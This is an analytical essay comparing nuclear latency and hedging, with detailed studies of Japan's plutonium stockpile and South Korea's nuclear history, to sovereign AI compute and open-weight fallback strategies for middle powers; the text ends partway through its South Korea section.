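# Nuclear latency and threshold states as a model for sovereign AI compute hedging

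## What nuclear latency is and why it is compared with sovereign AI

A country has nuclear latency when it has much of the technology, material and skill needed to build nuclear weapons but does not have the weapons. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published on the law and security site Lawfare in May 2026, Guy Ward-Jackson and Keegan McBride proposed an equivalent for artificial intelligence, which they called "AI latency". They argued that Europe cannot afford to compete with the American and Chinese developers of the best AI models, but needs to be able to field a "good enough" substitute quickly if it loses access to those models. Their clearest nuclear example was Japan, which holds large stocks of separated plutonium and has no bomb.

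Nuclear latency has a long history. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, counted ten states that have obtained nuclear weapons and 32 that have had a latent capacity at some point.

### How a power programme comes close to a bomb

Reactors and bombs both release energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium in a chain reaction. Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular number of neutrons) that a weapon requires. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is difficult because the two isotopes are so similar chemically and physically. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) puts typical reactor fuel at 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium at 90 percent or more. Uranium counts as highly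 enriched at 20 percent or more, and enough of it could be used to make a weapon.

Those percentages make reactor fuel look further from weapons-grade uranium than it is. For each kilogram of uranium-235, natural uranium contains about 142 kilograms of uranium-238, fuel enriched to 4 percent contains 24, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 0.1. Ignoring losses, an operator who has made reactor fuel has already removed about 118 of the 142 kilograms. The operator can reconfigure a commercial plant to continue enriching the uranium to weapons grade.

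Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel until someone reprocesses that fuel by chemically separating out the plutonium. This is easier than separating isotopes, though spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. American scientists developed reprocessing for the wartime bomb programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), traced civilian reprocessing to a mistaken fear that the world would run short of cheap uranium.

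Separated plutonium can go back into a reactor as fuel. There is some dispute over whether plutonium from ordinary power reactors would also make a good bomb, because only about 76 percent of it is plutonium-239, the isotope weapons designers prefer, compared with more than 93 percent in weapons-grade material. The Union of Concerned Scientists rejected the idea that this lower share makes the material safe. Even a device that misfired could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and states with advanced weapons skills could use the material with no loss of reliable yield, though a latent state may lack those skills.

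The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture and differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that both figures are about eight times too high, which would put the plutonium threshold at about 1 kilogram.

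A state needs more than fissile material to have a nuclear weapon. The simplest design, which the United States used at Hiroshima, drives two pieces of highly enriched uranium together. Plutonium weapons need implosion, the rapid and even compression of a sphere, which is harder to engineer. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Ariel Levite and Toby Dalton, lists the other requirements: a warhead around the nuclear core, a missile or aircraft to carry it, armed forces with the training and command procedures to use it, and a political strategy for holding the option without exercising it.

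Breakout time, the figure politicians quote most often, is the time from a decision to use a latent capability to a usable result. For nuclear programmes, analysts usually measure only the time needed to obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable material, because outsiders can observe and count material far more easily than they can judge a warhead design. Levite and Dalton warn that this shortcut can produce very misleading assessments.

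The IAEA has its own estimates for the next step, turning material into finished metal bomb components:

| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds or mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium still in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

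A state with stored separated plutonium is therefore in a different position from one with spent fuel in a cooling pond. But the estimates assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts, and they leave out final assembly. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera".

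### Why the treaty permits latency

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Article I prohibits these five from handing over nuclear weapons or helping other states acquire them, and Article II prohibits all other members from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring them.

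Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to try to detect whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. Article IV affirms that all members have an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

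The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, cap the plutonium a state may store, or define what it means to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a weapon. Safeguards test whether a state's declarations about its nuclear material, facilities and activities are correct and complete. Levite and Dalton conclude that a state can come within months of a bomb while complying with both the treaty and its safeguards, and that the treaty's negotiators understood this. Governments were more willing to renounce the weapon if they could keep an option for an extreme emergency. Under Article X, a member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a device in 2006.

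Lawful nuclear activity can still alarm neighbouring states. No treaty prohibits enriching uranium beyond 20 percent or casting plutonium metal, although Levite and Dalton point out that these activities have few peaceful uses.

### Latency and hedging

A country can become latent just by building a large nuclear industry, even if it has no interest in weapons. Hedging means deliberately keeping the option of building them, as insurance. *Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002/03) defines nuclear hedging as a deliberate national policy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons", so a state that is bluffing also counts. The option has to rest on the country's own technical capacity, and the time needed to build a weapon can range from several weeks to a few years. Levite thought hedging appealed to states mainly because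 it gave them some deterrence without a weapon and diplomatic leverage, particularly over the United States.

Bowen and Moran (2014), in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, shortened the idea to "nuclear latency with intent". Intent is harder to establish than latency because governments that hedge seldom admit it. Bowen and Moran look for it in the technical record, how politicians talk about the programme at home, and the diplomacy around it.

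Definitions of latency differ. Levite and Dalton use the term only for capability that has built up without a weapons plan, so a state that starts to hedge is no longer latent. Bowen and Moran use it more broadly and treat a hedging state as one that is latent and also has a purpose. Their definition is more practical for a comparison with AI, because outsiders can often establish what a data centre can do but can only guess at the mix of motives behind it. A threshold state is closer to having nuclear weapons than a state that is only latent. It has none but could build them fairly quickly if it decided to. Levite and Dalton estimate that such a state would need roughly three to six months to build at least one device, and they count only states that sought this position deliberately.

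In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang examined how states pursue nuclear weapons and classified hedging by a state's circumstances. A state that faces no acute threat engages in technical hedging. It develops the relevant technology but leaves open whether to build weapons, "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". Argentina and Brazil are examples, and Brazil even prepared two shafts for nuclear tests that it never carried out.

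Insurance hedging is Narang's term for the strategy of a state that faces an acute threat but has a security guarantee, a great power's formal promise to defend it. The state signals that it would build nuclear weapons under a stated condition, typically the loss of the guarantee. Japan, for example, relies on the American "nuclear umbrella", a promise of defence that extends to nuclear weapons. According to Narang, Japanese leaders have alluded to building their own bomb whenever Japan's security environment worsened, and the United States has responded each time by renewing its promise.

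A threatened state is a hard hedger if it has no such guarantee and its politicians have not agreed to seek a bomb. Its position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Sweden is one of Narang's cases, though an imperfect one, since Levite and Dalton describe how its exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s won it American help with civilian nuclear energy and a tacit commitment of protection.

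Shaw praises Narang's scheme but objects that its cases include only states that had explored acquiring nuclear weapons. The theory therefore cannot explain the majority that never did, including some that invested heavily in nuclear technology. Treating every national data centre as a hedge would be a similar mistake.

### Chips, models and withdrawable access

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, which involves processing huge quantities of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running a single copy of the finished model takes far less hardware, though the amount needed grows with the number of users. A country that cannot train a leading model may therefore still be able to run one.

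Frontier models are the most capable at a given time, and sub-frontier models trail them by months or more. "Sovereign AI" is a looser term and can mean chips, data centres, models or services that a state controls. A state may well have one of these without the others. For example, a domestic data centre can run a foreign model on imported chips. Much of the interest in sovereign AI comes from middle powers, meaning states with substantial resources that host no frontier model developer.

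Developers of frontier models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers never hold the model. The supplier, or a government with legal power over the supplier, can cut off one customer or a whole country. Ward-Jackson and McBride list disruption of this access and sudden export restrictions among the events that might set off a crisis. Governments that host the suppliers can also give countries different levels of access to chips and models, by written rule or case by case. This is tiered AI access, and the United States has both granted and withdrawn such access.

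*Beyond the binary* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) describes open-weight models as systems whose parameters are free for anyone to download and adapt. Safety researchers worry that such a release is permanent. *Beyond the binary* warns that developers cannot recall a model once it is out, and that users can get round its safeguards by training it further. The same permanence appeals to a government that fears losing access, because a copy on its own machines keeps working whatever the developer decides later. The government can still lose access to later versions of the model and to the supply of chips.

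The quality of the fallback depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gap at less than a year. In Narang's terms, a country that relied on American models and kept an open-weight system ready in case the United States cut off access would be an insurance hedger.

Scholars drew on nuclear history to study AI governance for years before anyone spoke of AI latency. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Latency and hedging are not a separate area. Several of these works examine how the leading states might restrict chips as they restrict bomb material, whereas Ward-Jackson and McBride take the perspective of states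 that might face the restriction. Hatz also reports that released model weights have no direct nuclear parallel, which complicates the comparison between chips and uranium. A state can get an open-weight model by copying the file, but it has to make plutonium or obtain it from someone who has produced it.

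## Japan's civilian plutonium programme and the weapons it did not build

Japan's latency grew out of decisions its governments made over more than three decades. They refused nuclear weapons, accepted American nuclear protection and built an industry that separates plutonium. Analysts still disagree about whether anyone meant these policies to work together.

### The three principles and the American umbrella

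The atomic bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed at least 200,000 people. Opposition to nuclear weapons became a mass movement in Japan after March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese tuna boat. By early 1955, a petition for a ban had collected about 32 million signatures in a country of about 88 million people, according to *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri. Also in 1955, Japan passed its Atomic Energy Basic Act, which limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

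The United States kept nuclear weapons on Okinawa from 1954 to 1972, and on Chichi-jima and Iwo-jima until 1968. It had administered these islands since the war, and Japan had not yet regained sovereignty over them, so the Japanese government could benefit from the weapons without openly defying the anti-nuclear movement.

China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. The following January, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato got President Lyndon Johnson to reaffirm that American protection of Japan included nuclear weapons. Sato said he could not report this publicly because opinion at home was too hostile.

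In December 1967 Sato announced the "three non-nuclear principles": Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into its territory. Albessard gives much of the credit to protesters, who had been campaigning against port calls by American ships that they suspected of carrying nuclear weapons. A month later Sato presented the principles as one of four pillars of nuclear policy, alongside nuclear disarmament, reliance on the American nuclear umbrella and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. He hoped this would stop the principles from overshadowing the umbrella. Governments of his Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) have refused to write them into law for the same reason. The Diet, Japan's parliament, adopted them as national policy in 1971, which gave them a lot of political weight but no legal force.

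### Weighing the bomb and joining the treaty

While Sato was making these commitments, government officials quietly studied, in 1968 and 1970, whether Japan should build its own weapons. They did so again in 1995, after North Korea's nuclear programme had become a concern. According to Albessard, none of the studies favoured a weapons programme, and each found that the costs and constraints would outweigh the benefits. The Japanese public learned of the studies only in the 1990s.

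*Outline of Japan's Foreign Policy*, an internal Foreign Ministry planning paper of September 1969, recommended that Japan not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being, whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also recommended that Japan always keep the economic and technical potential to make them, and avoid outside restraints on that potential. This is very close to Levite's definition of hedging, although the paper was not a cabinet decision.

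The planning paper and the studies are compatible. A government can conclude that building a bomb would be a mistake and still want to be able to build one later. So the studies are good evidence that Japan had no plan to make weapons, but much weaker evidence about whether it was hedging.

Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. Albessard writes that Japan's government would not join unless the treaty was compatible with American nuclear protection and took account of the security of states without nuclear weapons. Ratification barred Japan from making a bomb but still allowed it to separate plutonium under safeguards.

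### American permission to reprocess

Japan had a civilian reason to want plutonium. It imported most of its fossil fuel, and the oil crises of the 1970s made this dependence look dangerous. Its planners hoped to build fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume and so could eventually have freed Japan from imported fuel. Japan needed to reprocess spent fuel to supply these reactors with plutonium, and it built its first large reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo.

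The plant was ready to start in 1977. But much of Japan's reactor fuel came from the United States, and a 1968 agreement required American consent to reprocess it. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and pressed other countries to reconsider their own plans. Japanese officials objected that Japan had ratified the treaty only a year earlier and that European countries were already reprocessing. In September the two governments agreed to a trial in which Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years. Japan later adopted a method that converts plutonium and uranium together into a powder, without producing pure plutonium oxide.

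A new nuclear cooperation agreement replaced these limited approvals in 1988. According to Acton (2015), in *A Realistic Approach to Solving Japan's Plutonium Problem*, the agreement gave Japan blanket advance permission to reprocess spent fuel. The only other non-nuclear-weapon states with such permission from the United States were members of Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. The agreement's initial term ended in July 2018. It remains in force, but either government can now terminate it.

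Japan's plutonium programme may have been insurance against losing American protection, but Japan needed American permission to run it. A middle power that builds an AI reserve from American chips is in much the same position. In both cases, the supplier can do more to stop the reserve from growing than to take back what the other country already holds.

### How much plutonium Japan has

*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) put the country's separated plutonium at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Less than a quarter of this was in Japan. British and French companies had separated the rest from Japanese spent fuel under contract and had not yet returned it.

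| Location | Plutonium (kg) | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,781 | Mainly mixed-oxide powder |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3,907 | Mixed-oxide powder, material in production and finished fuel |
| Power reactors in Japan | 1,700 | Fresh fuel |
| Fast reactors and research sites in Japan | 524 | Fresh fuel and research material |
| **Total in Japan** | **9,911** | |
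| Britain | 21,693 | For fabrication into fuel |
| France | 12,788 | For fabrication into fuel |

(The rows for Japan add up to one kilogram more than the total because of rounding.)

Japan neither separated nor consumed any plutonium in 2025. The amount inside the country still rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes, because about 1.3 tonnes arrived from France as fuel for the Takahama power station. Japan's spent fuel contains about another 201 tonnes of unseparated plutonium.

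These quantities are unusually large for a state without nuclear weapons. The Cabinet Office also compiled other countries' figures for the end of 2024. Of those that reported, only the United States, Russia, Britain and France had more unirradiated civilian plutonium on their territory than Japan, and all four have nuclear weapons. Germany reported none.

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, so the 9,911 kilograms in Japan amount to about 1,240 significant quantities. This figure measures material rather than bombs. The 8-kilogram threshold is also disputed, and the Natural Resources Defense Council's much lower threshold would make the figure about eight times larger.

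Most of the plutonium is in mixed oxide, or MOX, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides used as reactor fuel. A bomb programme would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium chemically and turn it into metal. About 2.8 tonnes is in finished fuel, which workers would have to take apart first. The IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks for this kind of conversion applies only to a state that already has working facilities for it.

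The material is also reactor-grade. By the Cabinet Office's figures, about 67 percent of the plutonium in Japan is plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the isotopes that split most readily in a reactor, which is far below weapons grade. Reactor-grade plutonium can still be used in a bomb, but a reliable weapon is harder to design with it, especially for a country that has never built one.

All of Japan's plutonium is under IAEA safeguards, and for 2025 the agency found no sign that Japan had diverted nuclear material or had any that it had not declared. Japan's detailed records for the year show that operators could not account for 3.2 kilograms of plutonium at the reprocessing plants, which is less than half a significant quantity. The Cabinet Office explains that such gaps can come from measurement errors or from powder and liquid that stick to equipment. Safeguards are meant to give warning,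 and inspectors could not physically stop a government from openly taking the material.

According to Albessard, Japan has also not fully mastered some of the technologies it would need for a weapon, including detonation, metallurgy and miniaturisation (making a warhead small enough for a missile). Extra plutonium would not help Japan master these sooner. With only one percent of its domestic stock, Japan would still have about 12 significant quantities, and its first bomb would probably take just as long.

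### The unfinished plant at Rokkasho

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body, is now decommissioning the Tokai plant. Its much larger successor, at Rokkasho in Aomori Prefecture, would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, or roughly 1,000 significant quantities. Acton reported in 2015 that the Rokkasho plant had cost about $22 billion by 2013 and was 20 years behind schedule.

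In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), which advises the government on nuclear policy, expected construction at Rokkasho to finish in the fiscal year ending in March 2027, but did not expect the plant to recover any plutonium that year. The operator provisionally planned to recover up to 0.6 tonnes in the next fiscal year and 1.4 tonnes in the one after. By September the schedule was still open to doubt. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news, said the reprocessing policy lacked a clear path forward because the operator had postponed completion so many times.

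A separate plant at Rokkasho is supposed to turn the plutonium into MOX fuel, but its operator does not plan to start production until fiscal 2030. Acton had urged Japan to pledge not to run the reprocessing plant until the fuel plant was ready. On the current timetable, the reprocessing plant would start separating plutonium about three years before then. The Commission therefore expects the national stock to reach as much as 45.0 tonnes by March 2029, even though Japan's official policy since 2018 has been to reduce it.

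### Did Japan mean to hedge?

Richard Samuels and James Schoff (2015), in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, argue that Japan keeps the ability to build nuclear weapons as insurance in case American protection fails. In their view, neither a "nuclear allergy" nor a coming push to build the bomb explains Japanese policy very well. Narang similarly describes Japan as an insurance hedger.

Japanese leaders' statements give this some support. Several conservative politicians, including prime ministers from Nobusuke Kishi in the 1950s to Shinzo Abe, have asserted that Japan could build nuclear weapons. In 1977, Japan also fought hard for the right to reprocess. Acton points out that Japan's promise not to hold plutonium without a specific purpose sets no limit on the time between separation and use, so plutonium that Japan expects to burn in 20 or 30 years need not count as excess.

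Albessard is more sceptical. He writes that it "remains impossible to prove" a coordinated latency strategy at the highest levels of government. He warns against making too much of the leaders' statements, which he reads partly as signals to adversaries and to the United States, aimed at getting firmer guarantees. He finds Japan's consistency easier to show, since every internal study he discusses came out against building weapons.

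Acton instead attributes the plutonium itself to domestic politics, which made reprocessing very hard to stop. Utilities had sent about 3,000 tonnes of spent fuel to Rokkasho on the promise that it would be removed if Japan abandoned reprocessing. The governor of Aomori threatened to close the prefecture's ports to Japanese nuclear waste returning from Britain and France if the plant did not reopen. Yoshihiko Noda's government seriously considered ending the project in 2012 but backed down. Utilities also had few other places to put the fuel, and this remains a problem. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the cooling pools at three Japanese power stations would be full within five years.

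Acton's account explains why Japan continued such an expensive programme after its plans for breeder reactors had faltered. It also fits with more than three-quarters of the plutonium being in Europe, which would be a strange place to keep a bomb reserve. But a hedger would need only a small part of the 9.9 tonnes in Japan, so neither the European stock nor the delays at Rokkasho rule out hedging. Domestic politics also can't explain the 1969 planning paper.

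Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of proof. Albessard looks for a coordinated strategy, and nobody has found one. Levite's definition is easier to meet because it includes states that only appear to keep the option open, but it still requires a deliberate national policy. Most plausibly, Japan built its plutonium industry mainly for energy and kept it going largely for domestic reasons, while some officials and politicians saw the military option as a useful by-product. This also affects whether to call Japan a threshold state. Albessard notes that people often do, but Levite and Dalton reserve the term for states that sought the position deliberately.

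### What kept Japan from building a bomb

The American security guarantee is the obvious candidate to explain why Japan did not build weapons. Sato turned to Washington within months of China's test, and Japanese governments have relied on the nuclear umbrella ever since. Albessard cites a 2023 survey in which 85 percent of respondents wanted to keep the umbrella, while about 67 percent supported efforts towards nuclear disarmament.

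Legal commitments, above all the Basic Act of 1955 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also make a weapons programme politically harder to pursue and give its opponents legal grounds to object. But the Diet can amend the Act, and a government can leave the treaty on three months' notice. These commitments may therefore depend on a consensus that would have kept Japan non-nuclear anyway.

In the 1960s, public opinion forced Sato to keep Johnson's assurance quiet and helped push him into announcing the three principles. Albessard doubts that a "nuclear aversion" is what holds policymakers back today. He argues that they have repeatedly weighed the consequences and decided against building weapons. Japan could expect sanctions, diplomatic isolation and damage to its alliance with the United States. It would also be more vulnerable while it was building the weapons, because China, North Korea and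 Russia would almost certainly find out before it had finished.

The option to build a bomb may itself have helped keep Japan from building one. A country that knows it can build a bomb later has less reason to build one now, and its ally has more reason to keep it satisfied. Narang observes that the United States renewed its promise whenever Japanese leaders alluded to a bomb, which is consistent with this. But Sato announced the three principles in 1967 and Japan signed the treaty in 1970, several years before Tokai separated any plutonium. The option could have influenced those decisions only if officials expected to have it later.

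Japan's history doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed, because they have hardly varied independently. The guarantee, the Basic Act and strong public opposition were all in place by the mid-1960s and have remained so, and Japan has never built a weapon. Over the same period, China and later North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, and the Soviet arsenal grew. Japan's restraint suggests that a worse threat was not enough to change its policy while everything else stayed the same. Japan has never had its plutonium without the American guarantee, so we can't isolate the effect of latency.

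Latency and the guarantee may also be linked rather than rival explanations. If the United States protects Japan more firmly because it fears a Japanese bomb, latency works by strengthening the guarantee. The alliance may also have helped to create the latency, if the guarantee made Washington comfortable with Japanese reprocessing. Both could be true. Comparisons across many countries can do more to separate the two effects, though they have problems of their own.

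All this limits what Ward-Jackson and McBride can conclude from their main example. Japan shows that an American ally can hold a large latent capability for decades and stay non-nuclear. But Japan has never lost American protection, so nobody knows how quickly it could turn its plutonium into weapons, or whether it would try.

### The dispute over the principles in 2026

Japan's confidence in that protection has weakened since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The American *National Security Strategy* of November 2025 added to the worry by not mentioning the denuclearisation of North Korea. That month Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to confirm that the three principles would remain after a review of Japan's security strategy. In December one of her advisers told journalists that Japan should have nuclear weapons.

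The government's review, however, has concentrated on the principle that keeps other countries' nuclear weapons out of Japan. The United States is developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines that could operate near Japan and call at the American naval base in Yokosuka. In June 2026 the Japan Innovation Party (JIP), the junior partner in Takaichi's coalition, proposed a "realistic review" of the ban on entry. In August the Mainichi Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, quoted a JIP source who said the Prime Minister's Office had asked the party to go further than the LDP could. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed the story in *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). Xinhua has an interest in presenting Japan as a military threat, but here it was summarising Japanese reporting.

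In October Takaichi told parliament that there was room to discuss how to word the principles in the security documents. By November the government was leaning towards an exception for emergencies, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The model for this exception is a 2010 answer by Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada, who said that if Japan could not be kept safe without a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public. The precedent is useful to Takaichi because Okada's party had traditionally been more reserved than the LDP about the American alliance.

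None of these proposals would give Japan its own bomb. Kawasaki (2026), in *非核三原則と原潜* ("The three non-nuclear principles and nuclear-powered submarines"), notes that Takaichi has rejected both Japanese nuclear weapons and nuclear sharing, under which Japan would host American weapons and help decide whether to use them. That leaves port calls as the real issue. The government is responding to doubts about the American guarantee by trying to strengthen it, and is leaving Japan's latent capability alone. One would expect this whether Japan's leaders see a bomb as a last resort or do not see it as a serious option at all.

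Some of the other barriers are also under discussion. The coalition is considering nuclear-powered submarines, which would not carry nuclear weapons but would, in Albessard's view, require a change to the 1955 Act. The government may also delete a reference to the three principles from the preamble to its arms export rules, according to an Asahi Shimbun report summarised in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). That idea raised doubts even within the ruling party.

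A poll published by the newspaper Nikkei in December 2025 found that 46 percent of respondents favoured keeping the principles and 39 percent favoured revising them. Local assemblies have been more active in defending them. Lin (2026), in *视频丨日本在野党高层强调应坚持“无核三原则”*, a report for China's state broadcaster, says the assemblies sent the upper house nearly 300 petitions between October 2025 and October 2026.

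Brookings' *Japan's national security* notes that the revised documents are due in December 2026, years ahead of schedule. The LDP's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said on a programme on 6 December that writing in an exception had not been ruled out. On the same programme, his counterpart from the opposition Democratic Party for the People called for Japan to uphold the principles, and the Communist Party's policy chief called the exception absolutely unacceptable.

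## South Korea and Iran: an ally and an adversary near the nuclear threshold

The United States accepted Japan's plutonium programme but has been much less accommodating to South Korea, an ally it pushed out of a weapons programme in the 1970s, and to Iran, an adversary it bombed in 2025 and again in 2026. There is no public evidence that either country has built a nuclear weapon. Their histories show how far other governments will go to stop a state that gets close to building one.

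### How Park Chung-hee lost his bomb programme

President Richard Nixon said in 1969 that America's Asian allies should do more to defend themselves. By March 1971 he had withdrawn one of the two American army divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 troops, over the objections of President Park Chung-hee. Park then started a secret weapons programme. His officials arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and tried to buy a research reactor from Canada of the type India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. South Korea could present both purchases as part of its plans for civilian nuclear power.

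India's test made American officials more suspicious of such deals, and by early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of developing a bomb. They put pressure on both South Korea and its suppliers. Canada dropped the research reactor and wanted South Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it would supply a power reactor. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, but Park kept the French contract, which the treaty allowed as long as the plant was under safeguards. In June he told an American journalist that South Korea would have to develop its own weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

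The United States then threatened to hold back loans and export approval for South Korea's second power reactor, and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. Seoul cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Park gave in because he needed American reactors, credit and troops, and Washington could withhold all of them without using force.

Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, announced in 1977, revived South Korean interest in a bomb, and some related research continued. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. Park's intelligence chief assassinated him that October, and Chun Doo-hwan, who then took power and badly wanted American recognition, shut down most of what was left. American threats had ended the French deal, but the decision to keep the troops there probably mattered too, since an earlier withdrawal had started the programme.

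### The 2004 disclosures and the 2015 limits

The United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. In a joint declaration that took effect the next year, the two Koreas promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing facilities. North Korea broke the promise. South Korea has never built a plant of either kind, but in August 2004 it admitted to the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had conducted undeclared experiments. They separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. In 2000 they used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium to an average of 10 percent uranium-235 and a peak of 77 percent.

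The peak enrichment level was higher than the 60 percent that Iran later reached, but the amount of material was tiny compared with a significant quantity, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It disclosed the experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, so they might have come to light anyway.

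In November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, called South Korea's failure to report a matter of serious concern. It did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council, though it referred Iran in 2006. The tiny amounts involved and South Korea's cooperation explain much of the difference, and its friendship with the United States probably helped.

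South Korea's next large request was for American consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Its negotiators pointed to the advance consent Japan already had. They also argued that South Korea was running out of room for spent fuel and wanted to offer fuel along with the reactors it exported. A new nuclear cooperation agreement, signed in 2015 and running until 2035, granted only part of this. It allowed South Korean laboratories to carry out the early steps of pyroprocessing, a way of treating spent fuel that keeps plutonium mixed with other elements. It also set up a procedure for requesting enrichment below 20 percent, which a joint commission could later approve.

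South Korea has a great deal of plutonium in the spent fuel from its at least two dozen reactors, but no plant that can extract it. It would have to build one, which probably leaves it further from a bomb than Japan despite its advanced industry and missiles.

### What Seoul has obtained since 2023

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons, or ask the United States to station some there again, if the threat from North Korea grew worse. Around 70 percent of South Koreans polled at the time favoured a national bomb. In April Yoon and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which created a Nuclear Consultative Group for discussing nuclear planning and promised more visible American deployments, including a visit by a submarine armed with ballistic missiles. Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty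 and to its 2015 civil nuclear agreement with the United States.

The timing fits the pattern of hints and renewed promises that Narang found in Japan. Yoon got consultation, but the United States kept sole authority over its nuclear weapons and made no concessions on enrichment or reprocessing.

His successor, Lee Jae Myung, instead asked President Donald Trump at a summit in October 2025 to supply fuel for nuclear-powered submarines. Trump agreed to the submarines, and AFP's *What we know about S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine plans* (2025) predicted that South Korea would join the few countries that operate them. In a joint fact sheet in November, the two governments confirmed the approval and promised to work on ways to obtain fuel. The fact sheet also stated that the United States supported "the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject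 to the 2015 agreement and American law. This went further than any earlier American statement, though it did not itself permit either activity.

The submarines would carry conventional weapons, but they bear on latency because their reactors need enriched uranium, which gives South Korea another reason to want an enrichment plant. Standard safeguards agreements also let a state remove nuclear material from inspection while using it for a non-weapons military purpose, such as propulsion. South Korean officials have said the submarines would use low-enriched uranium, which reduces the concern but does not remove it.

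Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements began in Seoul on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). A South Korean official quoted in Yonhap's *Korea, US agree nuclear subs would serve as key alliance capability* (2026) said both governments saw the submarines as an important capability for the alliance. Later that month Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Public hints at building a bomb may have helped Yoon get the Washington Declaration, but they are a liability when Seoul is asking for nuclear fuel.

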